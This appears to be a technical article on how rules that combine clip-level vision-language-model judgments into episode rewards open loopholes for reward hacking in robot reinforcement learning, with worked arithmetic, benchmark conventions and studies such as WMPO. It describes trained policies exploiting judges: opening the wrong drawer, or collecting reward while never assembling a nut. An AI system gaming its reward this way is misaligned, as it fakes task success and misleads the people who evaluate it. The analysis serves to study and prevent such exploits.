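# How rules that turn clip-level judgments into episode rewards create loopholes

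## From clip verdicts to an episode reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A program called the policy chooses an agent's actions, such as the movements of a robot arm or the steps of a character in a simulated house. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode. Each attempt receives a numerical score, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Over thousands of episodes, the policy drifts towards whatever earns the most reward, whether or not its designers intended it. Rewards can come at every step, but Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe a single reward for the whole episode as the standard choice in many robotic applications.

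In a simulator, a few lines of code can set the reward by checking whether the drawer is open. A real kitchen has no variable that records this, so engineers increasingly use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and answers questions about them, as the judge. The judge often receives the video as short runs of frames, called clips, and scores each one separately. A fixed formula, the consolidation rule, then turns the scores into one episode reward. This rule determines which behaviour counts as success, and a poor choice leaves a loophole, which is a way to earn the reward without doing the task.

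### Why judges see clips

The simplest reason is that many judges cannot take in a long video. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) fixes its robot reward model's input at eight frames, and *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) gives an open-weight judge ten frames from the main camera. Other models accept hundreds of frames, with mixed results. *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem* (2026) found that two models stopped improving at about 128 frames, because more would exceed their input limit. Accuracy can drop well before that limit. *ROVER* (2025) tested two methods that read a whole robot video at once. Both did worse when the input passed ten frames, especially in stretches of non-expert movement, which make up most of what a policy does early in training.

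Cost is the second reason, though a weaker one than it used to be. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, cite the price and delay of large models as reasons to call the judge sparingly, and Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, query theirs once per episode to save computation. But Chen's judge costs about $0.19 per thousand judgments. At that price, one verdict on each of the 5,040 episodes that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used for a single training run in *CriticHack* would cost about a dollar, before video processing and serving. Cost still matters with large commercial models, or when the judge has to answer at every step. It is also a reason to show the judge few clips, since scoring every clip of an episode multiplies the calls.

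Clips also help to locate the moment of success, which may not be visible at the end of a video. Liu and colleagues compare every frame with generated images of the finished task and show the judge only the closest frame, or skip the judge if no frame is close enough. They don't rely on the last frame because the robot's arm may block the view by then. Outside robotics, *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (2026), a benchmark of seizure videos, cuts recordings into 30-second windows and, for one of its tasks, marks the whole recording as a yes if any window is a yes. This rule makes sense for a symptom that matters even if it lasts only a few seconds.

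### The rules

An episode has $N$ clips. The judge gives clip $i$ a score $p_i$, its probability that the clip shows success. The verdict $z_i$ is 1 (yes) if $p_i \ge \theta$ and 0 (no) otherwise, where the threshold $\theta$ is often 0.5. A consolidation rule computes the episode reward $R$ from these numbers.

Two invented six-clip episodes of a robot fitting a gear onto a peg show how much the rules can differ. In the first, the gear sits on the peg for a moment and then falls off, and the clips score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second, the robot fits the gear late and it stays on, and the clips score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold is 0.5.

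| Rule | Formula for $R$ | In words | Gear falls off | Gear stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-clip | $\max_i z_i$ | At least one clip gets a yes | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_i p_i$ | The highest clip score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Endpoint (last clip) | $z_N$ | The last clip gets a yes | 0 | 1 |
| First-and-last | $(1 - z_1)\,z_N$ | The first clip gets a no and the last a yes | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | $\sum_i p_i$ | All clip scores added together | 1.80 | 2.30 |
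| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$ | The average clip score | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Top-$k$ mean, here $k = 2$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)}$, with $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ | The average of the $k$ highest scores | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hold anywhere, here $m = 2$ | $\max_i \,(z_i z_{i+1} \cdots z_{i+m-1})$ | Some $m$ clips in a row get a yes | 0 | 1 |
| Hold at the end, here $m = 2$ | $z_{N-m+1} \cdots z_N$ | The last $m$ clips all get a yes | 0 | 1 |

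The any-clip rule is the maximum rule with a threshold applied afterwards. The top-$k$ mean runs from the maximum at $k = 1$ to the plain mean at $k = N$, and a hold rule that requires only one clip reduces to the any-clip rule or the endpoint rule. The any-clip rule gives these two episodes the same reward, while the maximum rule gives a higher reward to the one in which the gear fell off. The any-clip and maximum rules can be exploited with a temporary success, the endpoint rules with a convincing final scene, and the sum with prolonged or repeated scoring.

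### The success-detector study of 2023

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest early statement of the choice. The team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a vision-language model, to judge success by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?"

The researchers cut each episode, recorded at thirty frames per second, into non-overlapping subsequences of 211 frames. They kept one frame per second, which left clips of eight frames spanning seven seconds, the same size as the clips used in Flamingo's original training. In the simulated household, human raters marked whether an episode succeeded and at which frame. A majority vote settled disagreements, and the median of the marked frames became the point of success. A clip's correct answer was yes if it ended in success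 frames. For the robot, human annotators marked every frame in which the task was complete, and went back to marking failure if the robot undid its work. A gear clip got a yes only if it showed success throughout or a single change from failure to success, so a clip in which the gear went on and came off again got a no.

Du and colleagues used two rules to judge whole episodes, chosen according to what defines success in each kind of task. For the robot tasks, inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear, they used the first-and-last rule, which required the first clip to show failure and the last to show success. A gear task is complete when the world is in a certain state, so those two clips are enough to judge it. Checking the first clip keeps a robot from getting credit for a gear that was on the peg before it moved, which can happen in setups that run one task after another without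 clearing the pegs. For the household tasks, they used the any-clip rule. Success in these tasks, in their account, is a particular behaviour, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, which may happen at any point and leave no trace at the end.

The distinction is sound, but it separates domains rather than tasks. Some household tasks also called for a particular state of the room, such as a cactus left of the sofa or four objects arranged in a square. The any-clip rule accepts an episode in which the agent places the cactus correctly and knocks it away a minute later.

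The results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing yields 50%. On the household tasks, the fine-tuned judge with the any-clip rule scored 83.4% on unseen episodes of familiar tasks, 85.0% on episodes from new agents, and 59.3% on tasks absent from training. Human raters disagree enough that human-level accuracy is about 88%. On the gear tasks, filmed under the training conditions, the first-and-last rule gave 94.4% to 96.0% for insertion and 82.1% to 87.2% for removal, which had a fifth as much training data. These gear figures are somewhat inflated because the test set contained all the training episodes plus 2,076 new ones. With a camera the judge had not trained on, accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 91.0%.

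These numbers do not show which rule is better, because each domain used only one. The closest comparison is in an appendix. An older household judge that declared success if any single frame got a yes scored 71.7% and 70.4% on the first two household tests, while a model that read 32 frames from the whole episode together scored 80.6% and 85.4%. The two models also had different architectures, so the rule can explain only part of the gap.

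Du and colleagues used the rules to measure accuracy and to filter demonstrations. The judge sorted recordings made by human operators, and policies learned to imitate the ones it accepted. These policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of attempts, with 20 attempts per task. The researchers did not train any policy by trial and error against either rule. The operators were trying to move gears and had nothing to gain if the judge wrongly accepted a recording. In the published conclusion, the researchers call for further work "to avoid reward hacking" before anyone uses such a judge as a reward.

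### Measuring with a rule and optimising against it

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a system's reward but the system performs poorly at the real task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what people want, from the proxy used in training, and call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a household wants three rooms cleaned but rewards only cleaning the attic, so under the proxy a robot that cleans only the attic ranks above one that cleans the other two rooms. They proved that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant. Their proof concerns rewards attached to states and actions, so it covers a rule like the maximum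 only if the state includes a record of earlier clips. It still suggests that a better consolidation formula can make a loophole harder to reach but can't be expected to be safe against every policy.

A rule can be accurate on recordings and still fail in training. Suppose that in every 1,000 episodes, a policy initially produces 40 real successes, 950 plain failures, and 10 loophole episodes that the rule wrongly accepts. The rule is right 99% of the time, and its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. But training makes rewarded episodes more common, and a fifth of the 50 rewarded episodes are loopholes.

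A standard formula describes what happens next. Many training methods maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under that trade-off produces an episode $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each episode's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. As the penalty shrinks, the plain failures in the example disappear. Real successes rise from 4% to 80% of episodes, so the training curve looks very good, but loophole episodes also rise from 1% to 20%. The rule hasn't changed, but it now accepts every failure that remains, so its balanced accuracy on the new policy's episodes is 50%, the same as chance.

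A graded reward can make this worse. If loophole episodes score even slightly above real successes, as the fallen gear does under the maximum rule (0.90 against 0.80), a weak enough penalty leaves only loophole episodes. The formula also only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas real training produces new behaviour too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this possibility in its definition of a proxy, which may track the true reward where a base policy usually goes and diverge from it without limit where that policy rarely or never goes. Recordings from the base policy contain little or no evidence about those places.

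Filtering demonstrations falls between measuring and optimising. It can keep false positives already in the dataset, but it cannot make the robot produce more. Selection alone can still be unsafe, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relation between the proxy score and a reference "gold" score whether the proxy was used to train a language model or only to pick the best of $n$ samples.

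Experiments with robots support the arithmetic. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames as the reward. On the starting policy's episodes, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Training raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised openings of the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The same training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one (54%, where chance is 50%). Its overall figure was much higher because most failures were clumsy attempts that opened nothing, which were easy to score correctly. Gumbsch and colleagues report a worse result on a simulated nut-assembly task.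 Their unadjusted judge often labeled the task a success while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks against judges of varying quality. A judge's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with the eventual success of the policies trained against it ($r = 0.83$), so a poor score on recordings is a good reason to reject a judge. However, the correlation compares judges by their average error, which mistakes on a rare kind of episode barely affect until training makes that kind common.

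In the drawer and nut experiments, the judge was wrong about what the video showed, but a consolidation rule can create a loophole even when the judge is right about every clip. In the first invented gear episode, the gear was on its peg in the third clip, so the any-clip rule gives the episode full reward. That is a mistake only if the task was to leave the gear on the peg, rather than just to get it there.

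## Deciding what the task demands over time

Whether the gear that fell off its peg counts as a success depends on what the task was, so a better judge cannot settle the question. Someone has to decide when the task counts as done, ideally before choosing a judge or a rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that order for evaluation in general. It also points out that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% on first attempts, although a results table may show both as 90%.

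### Four demands

An end-state demand must be met when the episode stops; for example, the gear must be on its peg. An event demand requires something to happen at least once, such as a bell ringing, even if it leaves no trace. A throughout demand must hold at every moment, such as that nothing spills. An order demand concerns sequence; for example, the robot must put sugar in the cup before serving it. Du and colleagues' distinction between states of the world and behaviours covers the first two.

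Suppose a judge answers one question about each of six clips, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The same answers can mean success or failure, depending on the task.

| Demand | Question for the judge | Success requires | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Is the bell ringing? | At least one yes | Success | Success | Success |
| End state | Is the gear on its peg? | A yes in the last clip | Failure | Success | Success |
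| Throughout | Is the table free of spilled beads? | A yes in every clip | Failure | Failure | Success |

The clip judgments 0 0 1 0 0 0 are a success if the task was to ring a bell and a failure if it was to leave a gear on a peg. In 1 1 0 1 1 1, beads land on the table in the third clip and the robot then sweeps them up. The robot failed if the task forbade spilling, even though the table is clean at the end.

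For a single question, a yes in every clip implies a yes in the last clip, which implies at least one yes. This ordering makes the errors predictable when the rule doesn't match the task. A rule weaker than the task demands creates loopholes because it rewards failures, while one that is too strong withholds reward from real successes, which can also distort behaviour. If the task is to ring a bell once and only the last clip counts, a robot that rings it early gets no reward, and training would favour waiting for the last clip or ringing without pause. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that controls several kinds of robot arm, describes a milder case. The reward function of an earlier block-stacking benchmark required the arm to finish within a certain range of heights, so it missed clear successes in which the robot stacked the right blocks and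 then moved its arm elsewhere. The team therefore counted successes by eye.

A demand that must hold throughout, such as not spilling, needs to be paired with a required result, because a robot that never moves spills nothing. In the pouring task from *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the robot has to lift a small bowl without spilling beads during pickup and then transfer more than half of the beads into a larger bowl. The ban on spilling covers only the pickup, so a robot that later pours almost half of the beads onto the table can still pass.

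Order takes at least two questions. Let $a_i$ be the verdict on whether clip $i$ shows the robot adding sugar, and $b_j$ the verdict on whether clip $j$ shows it serving the cup. Success requires

$$a_i = b_j = 1 \quad \text{for some } i < j.$$

Applying the any-clip rule to each question separately would accept the steps in either order. Checking only the last clip may not work either. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks that require memory, includes a task in which the robot may put sugar into either of two cups and must later select the same cup. The last clip alone cannot show whether the robot succeeded, because the correct cup depends on what it did earlier. *RealDexUMI* (2026), a study of dexterous robot hands, credits a later step only if the robot has completed every earlier step in the same attempt. It uses these step credits to diagnose failures, while its main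 success rate depends on the final goal.

Some tasks limit how many times an event may happen. In one task from *FM-VLA* (2026), which gives a robot policy a memory of contact forces, the robot has to produce exactly one, two or three audible clicks and then open its gripper. An extra click is a failure. The task combines an event demand (at least $n$ clicks) with a throughout demand (never more than $n$). An any-clip or maximum rule applied to "is it clicking?" can't express the limit, because an additional yes never lowers the reward. A judge that sees only silent video must also infer the sound.

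### The same episodes under three definitions

Data from a real robot show how much these definitions can differ. For *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues recorded thousands of episodes on TriFinger, a three-armed robot that manipulates a cube, and in a simulation of it. In the pushing task, the robot had to move the cube to within 2 cm of a target position. In the lifting task, it had to bring the cube to a target position in the air, with its orientation within 22 degrees of the target. Pushing episodes lasted 15 seconds and lifting episodes 30. On the real robot, a camera system tracked the cube, so success was determined from a measured position, without a judge model.

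Let $g_t$ be 1 if the cube is at its goal at time step $t$ and 0 if it isn't, in an episode of $T$ steps. Gürtler and colleagues report three measures:

- Success, without further qualification, means success at the end: $g_T$.
- Transient success means reaching the goal at any time: $\max_t g_t$.
- Mean momentary success is the fraction of time steps spent at the goal: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_t$.

These are the endpoint, any-clip and mean rules, with time steps in place of clips. The averages for four of the datasets are:

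| Recorded episodes | At the end | Transient | Mean momentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, real robot, expert policy | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Pushing, simulated, half expert and half weak policy | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Pushing, simulated, policies from many stages of training | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pushing, simulated, expert policy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

On the real robot, the expert brought the cube to its target pose in 87% of lifting episodes but had it there at the end in only 67%. In the remaining 20%, about 480 of 2,400 episodes, the robot reached the target pose and then lost it. Frequent drops were one cause. The fingers also vibrated, and noisy estimates of the cube's pose made the robot shake.

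The gap is larger for the mixed pushing data, and nearly all of it comes from the weak policy, an earlier training checkpoint with random noise added to its actions. Gürtler and colleagues also list the expert half of that dataset separately, and it scored 0.94 both at the end and transiently. The halves are equal in size, so the weak policy must have had the cube at the target at the end of about 12% of its episodes ($2 \times 0.53 - 0.94 = 0.12$) and at some point during about 78% ($2 \times 0.86 - 0.94 = 0.78$). Gürtler and colleagues note that in pushing, a cube is much more likely to pass through the goal by accident than to come to rest there.

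The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The policies from many stages of training score higher than the half-weak mixture on success at the end (0.76 to 0.53) but lower on transient success (0.77 to 0.86). If used as rewards, the two measures would therefore be hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

Mean momentary success is the lowest figure in every row because it also counts the time the robot needs to reach the goal. It therefore can't show on its own whether the cube stayed there. In a 15-second episode, a cube that arrives at 5 seconds and stays scores 0.67, and so does one that arrives at 3 seconds and slides away at 13 seconds.

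These gaps measure the room for exploitation, meaning the share of episodes that an any-clip reward would wrongly count as successes before any policy had trained against it. They are not themselves reward hacking, because training rewarded the expert policies at every time step for keeping the cube close to its goal. Losing the cube reduced their reward, and nothing in the set-up favoured brief visits. With an any-clip reward, the weak pushing policy would start at about 78% success instead of 12% and would have little to gain from learning to stop the cube.

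Gürtler and colleagues chose success at the end as their main measure because a cube that is at its goal in the last step has probably been there for some time. This inference is safer in their set-up than in many others because their observations leave out the time remaining. A policy learned from their data therefore can't use that information to bring the cube to its goal just for the last step, as a policy that can tell when the episode will stop might.

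### When benchmarks count success

Many robotics benchmarks count success at any point in an episode. In Meta-World, a prominent set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, an agent succeeds if its success flag turns to 1 at any moment, even if it no longer reads 1 when the episode stops, according to the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation* page. The sample code on that page counts a success and ends the episode as soon as the flag appears, so it would miss a drawer that slid open again a second later. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu et al., 2025) rebuilds Meta-World for a faster simulator and keeps the convention, while noting that it is "less restrictive" than requiring success at the end. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on ten simulated robot tasks, also ends the episode when the checker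 reports success.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) state the convention most openly in their paper on *SOLE-R1*, a model that watches video and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. They count transient successes, such as briefly lifting an object, for consistency with earlier work, so their main result, at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, may include policies that don't keep what they achieve. Their criteria for the real robot are more varied. Touching a strawberry, lifting a can or closing a drawer counts at any point in the episode, but a can pushed towards a cube has to end up within 1 cm of it. Counting success at any point suits touching the strawberry, which is an event, but a closed drawer is a state, and the same criterion would also accept a drawer that bounced open again.

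ManiSkill, another robot simulator, records both versions by letting evaluation episodes continue after a success. Its *Setup* page for learning from demonstrations defines `success_once` as success at any point in the episode and `success_at_end` as success at the final step. The page says `success_once` is generally the only metric that matters for learning from demonstrations and the one that research typically reports, but it doesn't explain why. ManiSkill's *Setup* page for reinforcement learning lists the same two measures and states no preference. The *Logs and Results* page for RLinf, a training framework, describes `success_once` as the task success rate.

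An any-point measure can be lenient or strict, depending on the condition it checks. The original *ManiSkill* (2021) required the robot to open a drawer to 90% of its range and then keep it still for a period. A bucket of balls had to stand upright and still on a platform with every ball inside. These conditions include a hold rule, so a drawer that slides past the 90% mark without stopping doesn't count as a success at any point.

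Other benchmarks check for success at the end. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) evaluates every success condition at a moment fixed before the run. Li and colleagues require a mug pulled into a marked square to remain there after all motion stops, and a mug turned upright to stay upright after the robot releases it. The release requirement matters because a gripper can hold up an arrangement that collapses once the robot lets go.

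Gürtler and colleagues defend the stricter measure on the grounds that holding a pose is harder than reaching it. The any-point conventions rest mostly on custom, which is a fair reason to use them when comparing new results with old ones. An any-point score does limited harm if the policy trained on a reward that favours keeping the result. But the score is a poor check on a policy trained with an any-clip reward, because the benchmark then has the same loophole as the reward. Flicker would raise both the reward and the score, and the results would look like progress. Reporting both of ManiSkill's measures takes almost no extra work once episodes run to their full length, and the difference between them is the share of episodes in which success did not last.

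### What the labels assume

A judge model learns what success looks like from labelled video, and the labelling procedure adds its own assumptions about time. Bousmalis and colleagues trained RoboCat's success detectors on a label for every time step, but their annotators marked only the points where the task went from unsolved to solved or back. Each mark applied to all later steps until the next mark. They justified this on the grounds that a task solved at one time step is overwhelmingly likely to be solved at the next. An episode of 1,200 steps typically needed fewer than five marks, and often only one.

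The assumption is reasonable for RoboCat, which considers only tasks whose success can be judged from the end state. For example, an apple placed in a bowl usually stays there.

For an event, the same procedure changes what the label means. If an annotator marks the moment a bell rings, every later frame is also labeled yes, so the label means "the bell has rung" instead of "the bell is ringing". Frames from before and after the ring can look identical but have opposite labels, and a judge that sees only one frame or a short clip cannot learn to tell them apart.

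Flicker can cause labelling errors even for states. If a gear slips off its peg for half a second and goes back on, an annotator looking for the main changes may well miss it, and the label will show unbroken success. The method saves work because changes are rare in human demonstrations and ordinary attempts, the footage used to train the RoboCat detectors. A policy optimised against such a detector could make such changes common. This is an inference, because RoboCat used the detectors to sort recordings and decide when to reset the scene, and did not train a policy by trial and error against them.

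Schroeder and colleagues make a stronger assumption in part of their training data. They had no measurements of object positions for real videos of expert demonstrations, so they assumed that progress rises evenly with time. Frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames gets the value $(t-1)/(T-1)$. To teach the model that progress can also fall, they played some stretches backwards and kept each frame's original value. These labels suit demonstrations that stop when the task is done. But if a demonstration shows a robot ringing a bell halfway through and then withdrawing its arm, the labels give the ring 50% progress and the idle arm at the end 100%.

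## Rewarding any successful clip or the highest score

The any-clip and maximum rules base an episode's reward only on its best clip. Either rule can be a sensible choice, but both leave two loopholes, and a better judge can close only one of them.

### Why designers choose these rules

The main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance when the task will be finished. Training episodes often run for a fixed time, and one attempt may succeed a quarter of the way through while another succeeds just before the end. After an early success, the robot keeps moving and its arm may block the camera. The last clip can then look like a failure, but an earlier clip still counts as a success. When the task is to cause a one-off event, such as ringing a bell, the any-clip rule matches the goal.

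These rules can also reward a success that the judge misses in some clips. If a finished task stays in view for ten clips and the judge has an independent 50% chance of detecting it in each, the chance of missing it in all ten is about 0.1%. A designer can therefore set a strict threshold to reduce false positives and still catch most real successes.

In some problems, only the peak matters. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) applies a reward based on the highest score to drug discovery. Each step of an episode is a simulated chemical reaction that turns one molecule into another, and the most promising molecule may turn up halfway through. A reward for the total, or for the last molecule, can miss it. The maximum suits this search because a chemist can pick the best molecule out of the sequence and ignore the rest. It doesn't suit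 a task where a gear must stay on its peg, because a gear placed in the third clip may be on the floor by the sixth.

### One clip is enough

The first loophole is a brief true success, such as the gear that falls off its peg. Even a perfect clip judge can't close it, because the later clips show that the result was lost, and the rule ignores them.

The second loophole is a single false positive. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the clips from failed episodes, and its errors are independent. A failed episode of $N$ clips then passes with probability

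$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

If each clip has an independent $f = 2\%$ chance of being wrongly judged successful, the chance of at least one such error in 50 clips is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If only the last clip counts, the chance of a wrong reward stays at 2%.

| Clips in a failed episode | Passes any-clip, $f = 2\%$ | Passes any-clip, $f = 0.1\%$ | Passes last-clip, $f = 2\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
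| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 4.9% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% | 2% |

To bring a 50-clip episode's chance of passing back down to 2%, the judge could make only about one error per 2,500 clips. A judge that seems very accurate on single clips can therefore be useless under this rule.

The maximum rule has the same problem, even though it uses no threshold. Suppose clips from failed episodes score 0.2 on average, with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.1. The last clip scores 0.2 on average, but the highest of 50 independent scores averages about 0.42 and the highest of 200 about 0.47, so longer failures earn more on average.

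Episode length varies a good deal. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated LIBERO tasks in which test episodes average 164 steps in one group and 472 in another, or about 20 and 59 clips of eight steps each. The same judge, with its 2% error rate per clip, would pass 33% of failures in the first group and 70% in the second. If the policy can prolong an episode, it can earn more reward by doing so.

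Many systems slide a window along the video instead of cutting it into separate clips. An episode of 400 frames contains 50 separate eight-frame clips but 393 windows, if the window moves one frame at a time. Treating those as independent would give a pass rate of 99.96%, which is far too high, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight frames and tend to be wrong together. If errors come in runs that average $r$ windows, and the runs start at random, the pass rate is roughly

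$$P \approx 1 - e^{-Nf/r}.$$

Runs of eight windows give 63%, almost the same as separate clips, and runs of 40 give 18%. Still, a sliding window always passes at least as many failures as separate clips do at the same threshold, because the windows include those clips.

Errors on different clips may not be independent. A 2% error rate at every position implies only that the pass rate for failed episodes lies between $f$ and $Nf$, which for 50 clips means between 2% and 100%. Errors may cluster by episode, for instance. If the judge wrongly marks 20% of the clips as successful in one failed episode out of ten, and none in the others, the average error rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of failures pass. This clustering improves the accuracy of episode-level judgments but may be worse for training, because the episodes that pass probably have something in common, such as a gripper that hides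 the peg, which a policy can learn to reproduce.

### WMPO: judging imagined episodes

A robot system published in November 2025 uses the any-clip rule as a training reward. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The training takes place inside a world model, which here is a video generator that predicts what the camera would show if the robot took given actions. The procedure runs as follows:

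1. The researchers train a base policy to imitate 300 expert demonstrations per task.
2. They run this policy for 128 or 1,280 episodes and record its successes and failures. In the main experiments, these episodes come from a conventional simulator.
3. They fine-tune the world model on the recordings. From four frames and eight actions, it generates the next eight frames, and by repeating this it produces a whole imagined episode. The recorded failures matter because a world model that has seen mostly successes imagines failures badly.
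4. They train a classifier on eight-frame clips from the same recordings. The last clip of a successful episode is an example of success. Clips that end at least eight frames earlier, and all clips from failed episodes, are examples of failure.
5. From each starting image, the policy and the world model produce eight imagined episodes. The classifier slides along each one, a frame at a time, and the episode gets a reward of 1 if any clip's success probability exceeds a threshold chosen by validation. Otherwise it gets 0.
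6. The training algorithm compares the eight rewards and adjusts the policy. If all eight agree, it discards the group and samples another.

Average success on four simulated assembly tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with the smaller set of recordings and to 57.6% with the larger. The best alternative method reached 37.3% and 42.4%, respectively. Each task was tested outside the world model from 128 starting states. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance, success over 30 trials rose from 53% to 70%.

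Zhu and colleagues also claim that their design avoids reward hacking. They argue that short predictions invite it, whereas complete imagined episodes make it possible to judge the outcome more reliably. Their evidence about the judge is an F1 score above 0.95 on every task. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded) with recall (the share of real successes that the judge accepted).

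This evidence doesn't fully support the claim. Take 1,000 episodes at the base policy's success rate, so 336 successes and 664 failures, and assume that the judge recognises every success. An F1 of 0.95 then allows about 35 failures to pass, or 5% of them. In a 200-frame episode with 193 windows, a 5% pass rate corresponds to one wrong window in about 3,500 if errors are independent. The classifier must therefore be much better per clip than the 2% example, or its errors must be heavily clustered. It would be a usable judge for the base policy. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how often it wrongly accepts episodes from the trained policy, which was rewarded during training whenever the classifier made that mistake. This gap is common. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, the evidence that a reward model resists hacking comes from that model's own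 developers.

The stronger evidence that the reward was not badly hacked on these four tasks is that success rose outside the world model, where a policy that had learned only to trigger false positives would not have improved. Every run used the any-clip rule, so the experiments cannot show what it contributed or whether it did any harm.

Imagined episodes add another source of false positives, since the world model can generate a false success that the judge then correctly recognises in the video. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the square jammed on the stick on the real robot, but the imagined version, accurate until the last frame, did not show it getting stuck. They describe such cases as relatively rare, though they may be more common elsewhere. *DreamTrue* (2026) fitted a line relating policies' true success rates to the rates that people saw in videos from existing world models.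 At a true rate of zero, the line predicts an observed rate of nearly 9%, because those models showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. *WoVR* (2026) explains that long episodes suffer most because small prediction errors accumulate until the video shows something physically wrong, sometimes including a success. Under the any-clip rule, one such false success is enough for the whole episode to be rewarded.

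Wang and colleagues filter out invented successes by replaying the same actions in the world model with fresh random noise. If the judge accepts the first version and rejects the second, the episode no longer influences training. Average success rose by about three points with each of two world models, and by five to six points on the longest tasks. The filter can catch successes that depend on chance, but a trick that fools the world model or the judge every time passes both checks.

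Wang and colleagues also tried a WMPO-style classifier, trained on only ten demonstrations per group of tasks. They had to set its threshold to 0.5 because at 0.9 it rejected nearly every imagined episode. Training against it lowered average success from 43.4% to 31.7% with one world model and to 40.0% with the other. They attribute the drop to the scarce training data. They are probably right, because Robometer, applied clip by clip with the same rule, raised success to 50.6% and 53.2%.

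Robometer's results contain one hint that the rule works less well on longer tasks. On two of the shorter groups of tasks, Robometer did at least as well as a general-purpose model that judged each video as a whole. On the longest tasks, it raised success from 20.2% to only about 22%, while the whole-video judge reached 30.8%. This pattern would be expected from the rule, because longer episodes contain more clips and so more chances for a false success. But Robometer was also less accurate on recordings of those tasks, so the difference may come from the judge rather than the rule.

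### How training amplifies a rare error

The training algorithm in both studies is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It does not use an episode's reward directly but compares it with the rewards of other attempts from the same starting point. Each episode $i$ in a group of $G$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in episodes with a positive advantage more likely, and those in episodes with a negative advantage less likely.

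With rewards of 0 and 1 and $k$ accepted episodes, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a formula on which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its analysis. An accepted episode therefore gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a rejected one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For groups of eight:

| Accepted episodes | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
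|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts fail and the judge wrongly accepts one, that episode gets +2.65 and the rest get −0.38. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and gives +2.47 and −0.35, as in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). Either way, the false positive has seven times as much weight in the policy update as each correctly judged failure. A single real success gets the same boost, which is why the method can learn hard tasks from rare successes, but the algorithm cannot distinguish that success from a false positive.

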